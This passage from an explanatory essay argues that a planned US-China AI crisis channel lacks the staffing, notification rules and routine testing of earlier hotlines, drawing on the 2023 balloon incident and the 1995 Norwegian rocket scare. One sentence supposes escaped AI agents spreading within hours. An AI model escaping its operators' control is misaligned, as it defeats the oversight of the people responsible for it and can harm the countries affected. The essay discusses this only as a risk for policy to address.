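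The two defence ministries agreed on a separate telephone link in 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. China had also cancelled or suspended several kinds of talks, including military ones, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022.

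The equipment was available in each case. One reason for the silence is that Chinese officials may have no authority to speak until their leaders agree on a position, which takes longest when the facts are unclear. Another is that Beijing has often treated communication as a reward for good behaviour, so it withdraws contact when relations are worst. Some Chinese officials have also compared crisis arrangements to seat belts that encourage a reckless driver to speed. They worry that a reliable hotline would make American forces bolder near China's coast.

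AI incidents would put more strain on a channel than these crises did. Escaped agents could spread in the hours it took officials to agree on a reply. The company responsible might know far more than its government but hesitate to admit a fault that could bring lawsuits. A government receiving a warning could also suspect that it was false and meant to make the country disconnect important systems or reveal its defences.

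A government can also receive a warning and fail to pass it to the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway notified Russia before launching a scientific rocket, but the warning never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before it became clear that Russia was not the target.

The United States and the Soviet Union reduced such problems by opening Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1988. Duty officers staffed the centers around the clock, and treaties listed the events, such as missile launches, that required a notice. Most of the messages were routine, so officers on both sides got used to sending and receiving them when nothing was wrong.

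As far as is publicly known, the AI channel lacks most of this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments could start by naming duty officers who may confirm basic facts without waiting for their leaders, and by requiring developers to report serious incidents to them within hours. They could also send regular test messages, as Washington and Moscow have done every hour on their line.
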